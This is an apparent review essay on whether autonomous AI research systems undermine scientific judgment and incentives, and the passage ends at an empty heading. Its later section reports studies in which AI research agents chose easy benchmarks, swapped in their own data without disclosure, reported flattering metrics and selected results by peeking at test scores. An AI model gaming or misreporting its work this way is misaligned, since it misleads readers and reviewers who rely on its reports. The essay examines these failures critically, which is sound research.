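# Could fully autonomous AI research systems distort scientific judgment and research incentives?

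## Autonomous research systems and the argument against them

An autonomous research system takes a scientific study from idea to finished paper without a person deciding the steps in between. Current systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and can write prose and code and hold a dialogue. An LLM set up to act over many steps, for example by running code and reading the results, is called an agent. Most autonomous research systems are several agents working in sequence. Many sources call such a system an "AI scientist".

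Attempts to automate research predate large language models (LLMs). *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) traces them to the Robot Scientist programme of 2004, which automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. In 2009 its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Those machines worked in a narrow field and logged their hypotheses in a form that others could inspect. LLM agents can investigate almost any question that a computer can work on, and they write up their results as papers that look like any other. Critics object that these papers hide important choices, that researchers will use the agents to game publication, and that people who rely on them will lose the ability to judge results. They would keep AI as an assistant and leave reviewing the work to people.

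### How one system produces a paper

The AI Scientist is a well-documented example of an autonomous research system. Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia built it to do machine learning research, where experiments typically run entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March, describes the system. One version starts from a working program that people supply. The other writes its own code from scratch, and it produced the papers the team sent to peer review.

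A person starts each run by supplying a topic, which can be as loose as a workshop theme. An LLM drafts proposals that resemble paper abstracts, each with a problem, a method and an expected outcome. It then searches academic databases for similar work and refines the proposals based on what it finds. In the version that starts from supplied code, the LLM also scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. In that version, it is instructed to act as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish a paper that contributes significantly to the field.

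The experiments then go through four stages, in which the system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and performs ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributed. Each stage is a tree search. The system writes a plan and code for an experiment, runs the code for at most an hour, plots the results, and passes the plots to a model that can read images. If the code crashes or the image model flags a plot as misleading, the system marks the attempt as buggy. It then picks several attempts to extend, sometimes choosing a buggy one to repair and otherwise choosing one that an LLM rates as promising based on its performance figures, the course of its training, and the quality of its plots. At the end of the stage, an LLM chooses the best attempt, and the next stage builds only on that one. Some runs repeat an experiment from different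 random starting values so the paper can report an average and a spread. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out.

For the write-up, an LLM fills in a blank conference template using the notes and plots, searches the literature in up to 20 rounds for works to cite, and revises the draft. The image model checks that each caption fits its figure. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours, according to the preprint of the same work, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026).

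An Automated Reviewer then evaluates the finished paper. An LLM writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, then acts as the senior reviewer who weighs them and decides whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues tested this component on past submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. On papers from 2025, too recent for the model to have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would score about 50%. For a human comparison, the team used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Measured against each other, the committees also scored 66%.

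The two kinds of reviewer err in opposite directions, though. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while human reviewers made the same error 17% of the time. Humans rejected 52% of the papers that others had accepted, compared with 17% for the Automated Reviewer. Yamada and colleagues concede that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers. The Automated Reviewer's leniency still matters because the team also relied on it for the finding that papers get better with newer models and more computing, although that trend is probably real.

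### What human reviewers made of it

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a 2025 ICLR workshop on negative results in deep learning, to test them in peer review, where other researchers read submissions and recommend whether to accept them. The organisers had agreed to the test and told reviewers that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance. As planned, the team then withdrew its work to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for disclosure.

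How much this proves depends on how the papers were selected. Nobody edited them, but people picked the most promising outputs at every stage and checked that the code ran and implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues reply that without this selection the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair answer about what the system can produce, but the one-in-three success rate is for hand-picked papers, and the rate for everything the system writes would presumably be lower. The bar was also modest, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

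However, the system used models from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the result is a poor guide to what a system of this design could do at the end of 2026.

Lu and colleagues themselves list the system's common faults: naive or underdeveloped ideas, code that does not implement the main idea, weak methods and inaccurate citations. They also warn, much as the critics do, that automated papers could overwhelm peer review, inflate researchers' credentials, reuse other people's ideas without credit and cost scientists their jobs. They still expect the technology to speed up discovery greatly if people develop it responsibly. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, looks forward to communities of AI agents that build on their own earlier discoveries.

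### Degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" has a looser meaning in parts of the literature. Ding and colleagues apply the word to any LLM system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, so a program that only searches the literature can qualify. It helps to have a scale. A 2025 survey by Zheng and colleagues sorts systems into tools, analysts and scientists; Ding and colleagues also single out "closed-loop" systems. Put together, and described in plain terms, the degrees look like this:

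| Degree | What the system does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | One task on request, such as summarising papers or fixing code | Everything else |
| Analyst | Many steps towards a goal that someone has set, such as running and analysing an experiment | The question, and whether the result stands |
| Scientist | A whole study, from idea to paper | The topic, and what to do with the paper |
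| Closed loop | Repeated rounds of experiment, with each result steering the next | The overall aim and the budget |

Everyday chatbots and coding assistants work as tools or analysts. The AI Scientist belongs in the row of the same name, although people chose among its outputs. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist has moved up the scale. It began by generating hypotheses, and by August 2026 it could plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026). Google describes it as a collaborator in the laboratory, and how much it decides there depends on the team using it as well as on its abilities.

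Closed loops are rarer than the publicity suggests. Ding and colleagues found them in nine of the 24 working systems they examined. In seven of the nine, the loop consisted of mechanical re-runs. Only one included outside validation of its results within the loop, and it predates LLM agents. Mathematics is better suited to autonomy because software can check a formal proof step by step, and AI systems have recently settled well-known open problems in the field.

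### Automation inside AI companies

AI companies are a natural place to look for automated research because they have the models and computing power, and their experiments run on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents used by its own staff in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the source used here for these figures, also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so some of the rise could reflect different tasks rather than better agents.

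Success rates also varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers clearly still value them. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. When researchers were asked what they would sacrifice to keep their agents, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

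Google DeepMind has given two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that people remained involved even where components were becoming automated. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development, called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He has also said that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, though Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, notes that the lab has not disclosed how much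 of the budget they control.

Both accounts could be true. Agents may speed up many parts of the work while the slowest parts limit the overall pace, and OpenAI's uneven success rates would be consistent with this. But the October finding deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes something newer, because it came from a formal assessment, while the November remark came from an interview.

Company research also faces a different check from published papers. If an agent's finding is wrong, the company's next model is likely to be worse, which hurts the company.

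### How science checks itself, and what it rewards

Peer review is the first check on a paper, and it is fairly shallow. A few volunteers read the manuscript while keeping up with their own work. They look for gaps in the reasoning, missing comparisons and claims the data don't support, but they rarely rerun the analysis, and they mostly see only what the authors chose to report. Replication, in which another team repeats the study, is a much harder test, but it is slow and expensive and earns little credit, so most papers never undergo it.

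Reputation partly fills the gap. Researchers are accountable for the papers they sign, and colleagues learn over the years whose results hold up. An AI system has no career to lose, so reputation can work as a check only through the people who sign its papers.

Those people have careers that depend on publishing. Universities and funders have to compare specialists whose work they cannot fully assess, so they rely on the number of papers, the standing of the venues that accepted them, and how often other papers cite them. In computer science, the most important venues are the leading conferences, which already struggle with a growing number of submissions. Researchers are rewarded as soon as a paper is accepted, but if the result is wrong, nobody may discover it until years after they got the job or grant, if at all.

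### The argument

Critics raise different objections. Bisht and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Ding and colleagues summarise, argue that today's agents are capable co-scientists but are unsuited to autonomous discovery. Their reasons include a biased choice of problems and a lack of unwritten laboratory know-how. The broader case against full automation also concerns the people and institutions around the machines, and it has five premises.

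1. **Autonomous research systems make consequential choices that the finished paper conceals.** Any study leaves its analyst many defensible options, each of which can change the result; methodologists call them researcher degrees of freedom. The AI Scientist exercises them throughout its tree search, and a reader of the manuscript sees mainly the branch that survived.

2. **Review cannot catch these choices.** Reviewers judge the manuscript. They seldom receive the process log, meaning the record of every step, run and discarded result behind the paper, and would hardly have time to read it. An automated reviewer that works from the same manuscript is no better placed.

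3. **Careers reward accepted papers, so researchers will use the systems for gaming.** Gaming is doing what raises a measure of success without making the contribution it is meant to measure. Once a paper costs some hours of computing, a researcher can generate many and submit the ones most likely to get in. This takes no fabricated data, and perhaps no bad intent.

4. **People who delegate research lose the ability to judge it.** Scientific judgment is the ability to decide which questions matter, which methods fit, when to abandon an idea and what a result shows. Researchers acquire it by doing research. If they hand the work over, critics expect them first to stop checking the output and later to lose the skill they would need to check it. Students might never acquire it.

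5. **Augmentation avoids these harms.** Augmentation means that AI helps with research tasks while researchers keep the choice of question, the review of the work and responsibility for the conclusions. Someone who has followed an analysis knows which choices went into it, can answer for them, and stays in practice.

The conclusion is that researchers and the institutions that fund and publish them should prefer augmentation to full automation.

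The premises depend on one another. Hidden choices would do limited damage if reviewers could find them, and weak review would matter less if nobody stood to gain from it. The loss of judgment makes these problems worse over time, because reviewers come from the same population as authors. The premise about augmentation is needed for a separate reason, which is that the harms of automation favor augmentation only if augmentation avoids or at least reduces them.

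## What scientific judgment is and how much of it machines supply

The argument against full automation assumes that research depends on scientific judgment and that machines supply too little of it. But judgment is several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. Researchers have to choose problems and methods, drop hypotheses, interpret results, and recognise anomalies, which are results that should not occur if the researchers' assumptions are right.

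Anomalies are hard to recognise because most odd results come from a bad sample or a faulty instrument. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of Daniel Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry. Under the accepted theory, no periodic crystal could produce one. Other researchers were hostile for several years, but Shechtman had found a new kind of ordered solid, the quasicrystal, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. That may be right, but many crystallographers wanted to discard it too, and this part of judgment is rare among people as well.

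### Tacit knowledge

Some of this ability is hard to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that people know things they cannot fully state, and called this tacit knowledge.

Suppose researchers have made a new solid material for batteries and want to know how easily lithium ions move through it. They press the powder into a pellet, heat it, attach electrodes and measure its electrical response at many frequencies. The resulting curve combines the resistance inside the material's grains, at the boundaries between them and at the electrodes. An experienced researcher can separate these three resistances, and may notice that a curve has the wrong shape or that a result looks too clean, without being able to say exactly why. Such a researcher may also know that a published recipe tends to leave an unwanted second substance in the pellet, or that one supplier's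 reagent behaves differently from another's. Papers rarely mention such things, so a model trained on papers has little chance to learn them.

Other scientists find this knowledge mysterious too. *Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026), a mathematician's account of a decade of talking to people in other fields, compares biologists' intuition for setting up an experiment to witchcraft.

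Polanyi's argument is about what people can state, but machines can also learn from examples. Image-recognition software learned to tell faces apart this way, without anyone writing down the rules. Bisht and colleagues themselves suggest training future systems on videos of laboratory work with comments by experienced researchers, which would make little sense if machines could not acquire tacit knowledge even in principle. In practice, such recordings are expensive to make and hard to standardise.

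### The case against autonomy in the natural sciences

Bisht and colleagues build their case around the search for a solid electrolyte for batteries. In an ordinary lithium-ion battery, ions travel between the electrodes through a liquid. A solid-state battery replaces that liquid with a solid electrolyte, which has to conduct ions well, stay stable next to the electrodes, and be manufacturable. Bisht and colleagues argue that four problems stand in the way of autonomous AI scientists and that bigger models and better tools will not remove them, though they do not rule out such systems.

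The choice of problem is the earliest of these. AI methods need a number to optimise, so they draw researchers towards problems that already have one. This is a version of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest, and end up believing that the rest does not exist. Software can estimate an electrolyte's ionic conductivity, which makes conductivity a convenient target even if the real bottleneck is that the material reacts with the electrode. MatterGen, a model that generates inorganic materials, will optimise for whichever property its user names, but someone who knows the field still has to name the right one. The worry that AI draws researchers towards measurable problems fits data showing that research topics narrow as AI use spreads.

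Missing records of failure are another problem. Several groups may have tried a family of electrolytes and given up on it, and a model that draws only on published papers may well recommend it again. There is good evidence that records of failure are useful. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on one laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses picked better conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds than experienced chemists did. They also cite a 2025 study of reaction prediction by Toniato and colleagues, which started with a model that was 52.9% accurate. Training it on 22 successful reactions and 748 artificial negative examples raised its accuracy to 58.6%, while conventional training on the 22 successes alone raised it to 54.9%. With 220 successes, conventional training did better than training that included negative examples.

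These results support the diagnosis but also suggest that the problem is fixable. A fairly small record of failures can help a great deal, and a system that runs its own experiments produces one as it works.

Bisht and colleagues also argue that training narrows the range of ideas a model proposes. After a model learns from text, its developer usually adjusts it towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer what is familiar. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues measured a loss of variety from this kind of training. For electrolytes, models are expected to keep proposing LLZO and NASICON, two families that dominate the literature, and to neglect less familiar chemistry.

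The last problem is that most scientific benchmarks, the standard tasks on which developers score models, ask for a single prediction and involve no physical experiment. Suppose a material conducts far worse in the laboratory than in the simulation. A good researcher asks whether the simulation left out the resistance between grains, and may learn more from the mismatch than from a success. A system rewarded for agreement between the two might discard the material. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and independent experimenters had made 736 of them by the time the work was published. The gap is partly due to how slow synthesis is, which is also why predictions alone are a poor measure of discovery.

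Tests on real data can have a similar weakness. *No. 028*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), describes AI-Newton, a system that recovered Newton's second law and the conservation of energy from noisy measurements without any built-in physics. This is an impressive way to form hypotheses, but the system's makers already knew the right answers, so they could tell when it had succeeded.

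The most direct evidence about anomalies and dropped hypotheses comes from April 2026 results by Ríos-García and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues report. Across more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26% of cases. This is a poor record on parts of judgment that a finished paper tends to hide. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the results are not independent support. The figures would also be more informative alongside the same figures for people, who often overlook evidence against their own ideas.

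### The hypothesis hivemind

Bisht and colleagues ran an experiment, which they call the hypothesis hivemind, to test whether models converge on the same ideas. They tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI on 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them. This task has a correct answer, so the outputs should agree. In the other, a model read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it, so the outputs should vary. Each model did each task ten times per paper, which produced 24,480 hypotheses.

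The team then converted each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. On the task with a correct answer, hypotheses from different companies' models had a similarity of 0.77 in materials science and 0.81 in biology. On the open-ended task, the figures were 0.64 and 0.69, not much lower than the similarity between hypotheses from a single model.

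The team also calculated a Vendi score to measure how many different ideas a set contains, which average similarity does not measure. For ten hypotheses, the calculation divides the 10 × 10 table of similarities by ten and takes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ₁₀ of the result, which add up to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), and it ranges from 1 for ten identical hypotheses to 10 for ten with nothing in common.

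| New hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model and same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, different companies and same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Similarity, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas in ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in ten from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

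Asking ten models instead of one therefore adds less than one distinct idea, so a laboratory that consults several chatbots may not get the range of independent opinions it hopes for.

The experiment is weaker evidence that machines are less original than people, because no people took part. Ten scientists who read the same paper and each proposed the next step in one sentence might also overlap a good deal. The instructions also made the answers more alike by telling every model to start from a gap or open question that the paper identified. The experiment also doesn't show that training on human preferences caused the convergence, which would require comparing models before and after that training. The 12 models included small ones such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the strongest models of late 2026.

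### Better models and biased humans

Bisht and colleagues argue against expecting better models to close the gap. They say that more published successes cannot teach what failures would, and that a larger model trained towards the same preferences will converge on the same ideas more fluently. They add that the software built around a model hardly helps. In the agent runs that Ríos-García and colleagues studied, the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%.

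That figure is awkward for their case because it suggests not only that adjusting agents is a waste of effort, but also that switching to a better model may make a large difference. Developers can also change how a model is trained, not just its size. Bisht and colleagues recommend changes such as training on simulators that can mark an answer wrong, adding failed experiments to the training data, and keeping an explicit record of the system's confidence in each hypothesis. If companies adopt these, the obstacles could shrink quickly. The paper makes a good case that scale alone is not enough, but its argument that the remedies are far away is weaker.

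Defenders of automation also point to successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The paper's answer is persuasive here. People had stated the protein-folding problem fifty years earlier and had a clear way to check predictions, so AlphaFold shows how well a machine can solve a problem after people have chosen it and set the test.

Another reply is that human scientists are biased and often wrong. Bisht and colleagues accept this but say that AI should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals criticise results and try to replicate them. If AI systems share the same biases, adding more of them will not provide the same correction. This is right, but other AI systems need not be the only check, since a published AI result can face the same critics as a human one. The argument is strongest against automating both research and its review.

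### Mathematics as a test

Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because proofs are quick to check. Mathematics is therefore a good field for seeing how much judgment machines show when slow experiments do not limit them.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the release, sorts them into 372 results across 17 areas. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42%, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs, and 14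 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

The wave went well beyond one company. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

The largest result was the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one vertical line, which would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are spread out. One of OpenAI's October results had proved a weaker version, that no zeros lie to the right of a line further out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof made with the company's Claude models. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann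 Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the length at more than 250,000 pages.

A day later the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. They checked the proof against four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on the Xena Project blog nine days earlier: whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output, and several independent programs checked the logic. One of these programs accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof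 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

These results favour the machines most clearly on the choice of method. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that almost all of its 372 results came from one agent and one prompt, which would leave little room for a person to suggest an approach along the way. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. The model used it in two solutions to problems that "could not be farther apart". Seeing that a technique from one area fits an unrelated problem is a very good example of choosing a method. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of autonomy, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude, but it shows that the ability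 extends to the hardest problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), points out that people had named this problem in advance as a test of AI, so nobody can say that the AI happened to pick an easy one.

The results are also evidence that models do more than repeat the consensus. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, and some disprove conjectures more than 50 years old. djbinder finds that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. AI therefore refutes conjectures about as readily as people do, at least where a proof can show the conjecture is false.

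There is much less evidence about dropping hypotheses. A model that solves a hard problem has presumably abandoned many approaches, but OpenAI published summaries of the attempts for only ten of its results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model dropped bad ideas early or tried so many that one worked. Either method would work in mathematics, where another attempt takes only a little computing, but trying many ideas would not work in a laboratory where each attempt takes months.

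The results show very little about AI's ability to choose problems, because mathematicians had already posed them. That was also true of AI's earlier successes. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that many of these answered questions from the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős.

Language models can rank existing problems. They made ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) by comparing problems in pairs for importance, and OpenAI's release included proofs for 90 of the listed problems. But one of the ranking criteria is fame, which comes from people's earlier judgments, and ProofAtlas notes that the list is not an expert consensus. A harder test would be whether a model can pose a new question that mathematicians find worth pursuing. Bisht and colleagues suggest that systems could learn this kind of judgment from public peer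 reviews, especially reviews of research proposals, where reviewers judge an idea before anyone knows the result.

### What the Leiden Declaration leaves to people

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) had already set out what mathematicians want to keep. It appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It holds human authors alone responsible for a paper's correctness and citations, even when AI produced the argument, and gives credit to people. The drafters want experts to judge which questions matter by the questions' deeper significance. They fear that companies will instead steer the field towards questions that suit automation, another case of the McNamara fallacy. They count understanding, as well as theorems, among the things that mathematics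 produces.

Most of this concerns who *should* exercise judgment, so no proof could refute it. The parts about what machines can do have become outdated faster, since the Declaration describes the technology of May 2026. It warns that automated arguments are often plausible but wrong, and that translating a statement into code can introduce errors. The check of the Riemann proof addressed both dangers. The concern about convenient problems also seems less urgent when AI is solving the problems that mathematicians discuss most, although incentives could still move the field toward convenient problems over time.

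Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, goes further and argues that machines cannot take over the choice of problems at all. Time, attention and money are limited, so someone has to decide which problems deserve them, and that depends on what people value. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. The accountability argument holds however capable the systems become, but the values argument is weaker, because a machine might predict what people would value at least as well as a funding committee does. Whether people should keep the decision even then is a moral and political question.

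Interpretation is the part of judgment that mathematicians most clearly still have to do. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody yet understood it. Everyone can now rely on the hypothesis being true, but mathematicians cannot reuse the ideas in the proof until someone explains them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do all sorts of new things with them, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. Aaronson also notes the alternative of letting AI understand and apply the ideas as well. The October and November results don't rule that out, because machine-checking a proof shows whether the argument is valid but not how well the machine could explain it.

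A checked proof also has an advantage that few other scientific results share, because it is valid no matter how many attempts failed before it. OpenAI could withhold its record of attempts for 362 of the 372 results without weakening the proofs that Lean had checked. In an experiment or a data analysis, the failed attempts are part of the evidence. An effect that appears in one analysis out of fifty means far less than one that appears in all fifty, and a reader who sees only one successful analysis cannot tell which kind of effect it shows.

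## Hidden choices in automated analyses

Suppose a researcher wants to use a national health survey to find out whether coffee is good for people. The researcher has to choose a measure of health, decide whom to leave out, decide which other differences between people to adjust for, and pick a statistical model. These choices are called researcher degrees of freedom, and each has several defensible options. Five decisions with three options each allow 243 analyses, and a paper usually reports only a few.

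The first premise of the argument against full automation is that autonomous research systems make such choices without disclosing them in their papers. Human researchers do this too, so the premise matters most if automation makes the problem larger or harder to detect.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. When there is no real effect, a single significance test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and k independent tests have a 1 − 0.95^k chance of at least one. This comes to 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100. P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant and reporting only that one, so readers see a p-value calculated as if the researcher had run a single test.

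Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If a fluke in the survey makes coffee drinkers look healthy, it will probably show up whether or not the analyst adjusts for income, so the second analysis adds little chance of a new false positive. If 100 analyses overlap so much that they amount to 10 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. If they always agree, it stays at 5%.

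*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) simulated thousands of series of investment returns, each with eight possible predictors unrelated to the returns. The best of the eight looked significant in 39% of the series, close to the 34% that the formula gives for eight independent tests. The difference is probably because each test had a false-positive rate slightly above its nominal 5%.

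Researchers can also run into this problem without trying many analyses. An analyst who looks at the data first may run only one test, but would have run another if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this "the garden of forking paths". The analyst need not be dishonest, and may be unaware of it.

### From visible errors to hidden ones

The first version of The AI Scientist, from 2024, made mistakes that were easy to see. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it in early 2025 and found that coding errors stopped five of its twelve experiments. Some of its manuscripts had placeholder text where the conclusions belonged. Beel's research group later hosted a separate reproduction, *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), which archived its raw logs and generated papers so that others could check them. These results are now mainly of historical interest,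 because later systems write papers that look finished and whose faults are harder to find.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four such faults. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects the row based on a combination of conditions, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples and then write a paper about it.

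**Choosing easy benchmarks.** The team made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random names, and asked each system to pick four on which to test its method. It also gave each dataset a best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist spread its choices fairly evenly across five difficulty levels when it could not see the previous scores, with 18% at the easiest level. When it could see the scores, 47% of its choices were at the easiest level.

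Machine-learning researchers train a program on one part of the data, use a second part (the validation data) to choose between versions, and keep a third for a final test. To check whether two AI research systems peeked at the test data, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a program developed without using those labels could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system had peeked, but The AI Scientist reported test scores of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another, after replacing the supplied data with a sample of it or with data it generated itself. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. Its papers did not disclose them, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either.

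**Reporting flattering metrics.** The team supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. It then corrupted the test data so that one measure would give a worse score than the other. Neither system consistently reported the better score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist replaced both measures with others in 16 of its 40 runs.

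**Selecting results after the fact.** Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use an LLM to pick the best one. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates ranked by training and validation scores, then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate appeared to do best on the final test. A system that didn't use the final test to choose would have made the same choices as before the reversal.

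| Candidate selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist picked the worst candidate about half the time once that candidate's test score looked good. This has the same effect as p-hacking, because the highest of several test scores is partly due to luck, but the paper presents it as the result of a fair test.

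The results only partly support the critics. The systems showed no sign of cheating on two of the four tests, and several of their bad choices look careless rather than self-serving. But a careless choice can still mislead a reader who doesn't know about it. The models in the study are now old, and better ones may well choose datasets more sensibly. They would not necessarily fix the selection of results, because the software shows test scores to the model that makes the selection. Developers could fix that by hiding the scores until the system has chosen.

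### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could find these failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and asked an LLM to say which ones did. Given only the paper, the LLM was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Given the process log and code too, it was right 74.0% of the time. The improvement was largest for leaks of test data into training, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

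This is good evidence for the critics' claim that the manuscript hides what matters, but weaker evidence that logs solve the problem. The team had to plant some of the failures because the systems rarely or never produced them, and planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The only auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model, and a person or a stronger model might do better.

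Even with the logs, the auditor also raised many false alarms. It caught 78% of the projects that had the failure, but it flagged 30% of those that did not. If one paper in ten had a given failure, fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would actually have it. An auditor of this quality could help an editor decide which papers to examine more closely, but the editor could not reject papers based on its flags alone.

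### Opposite conclusions from the same data

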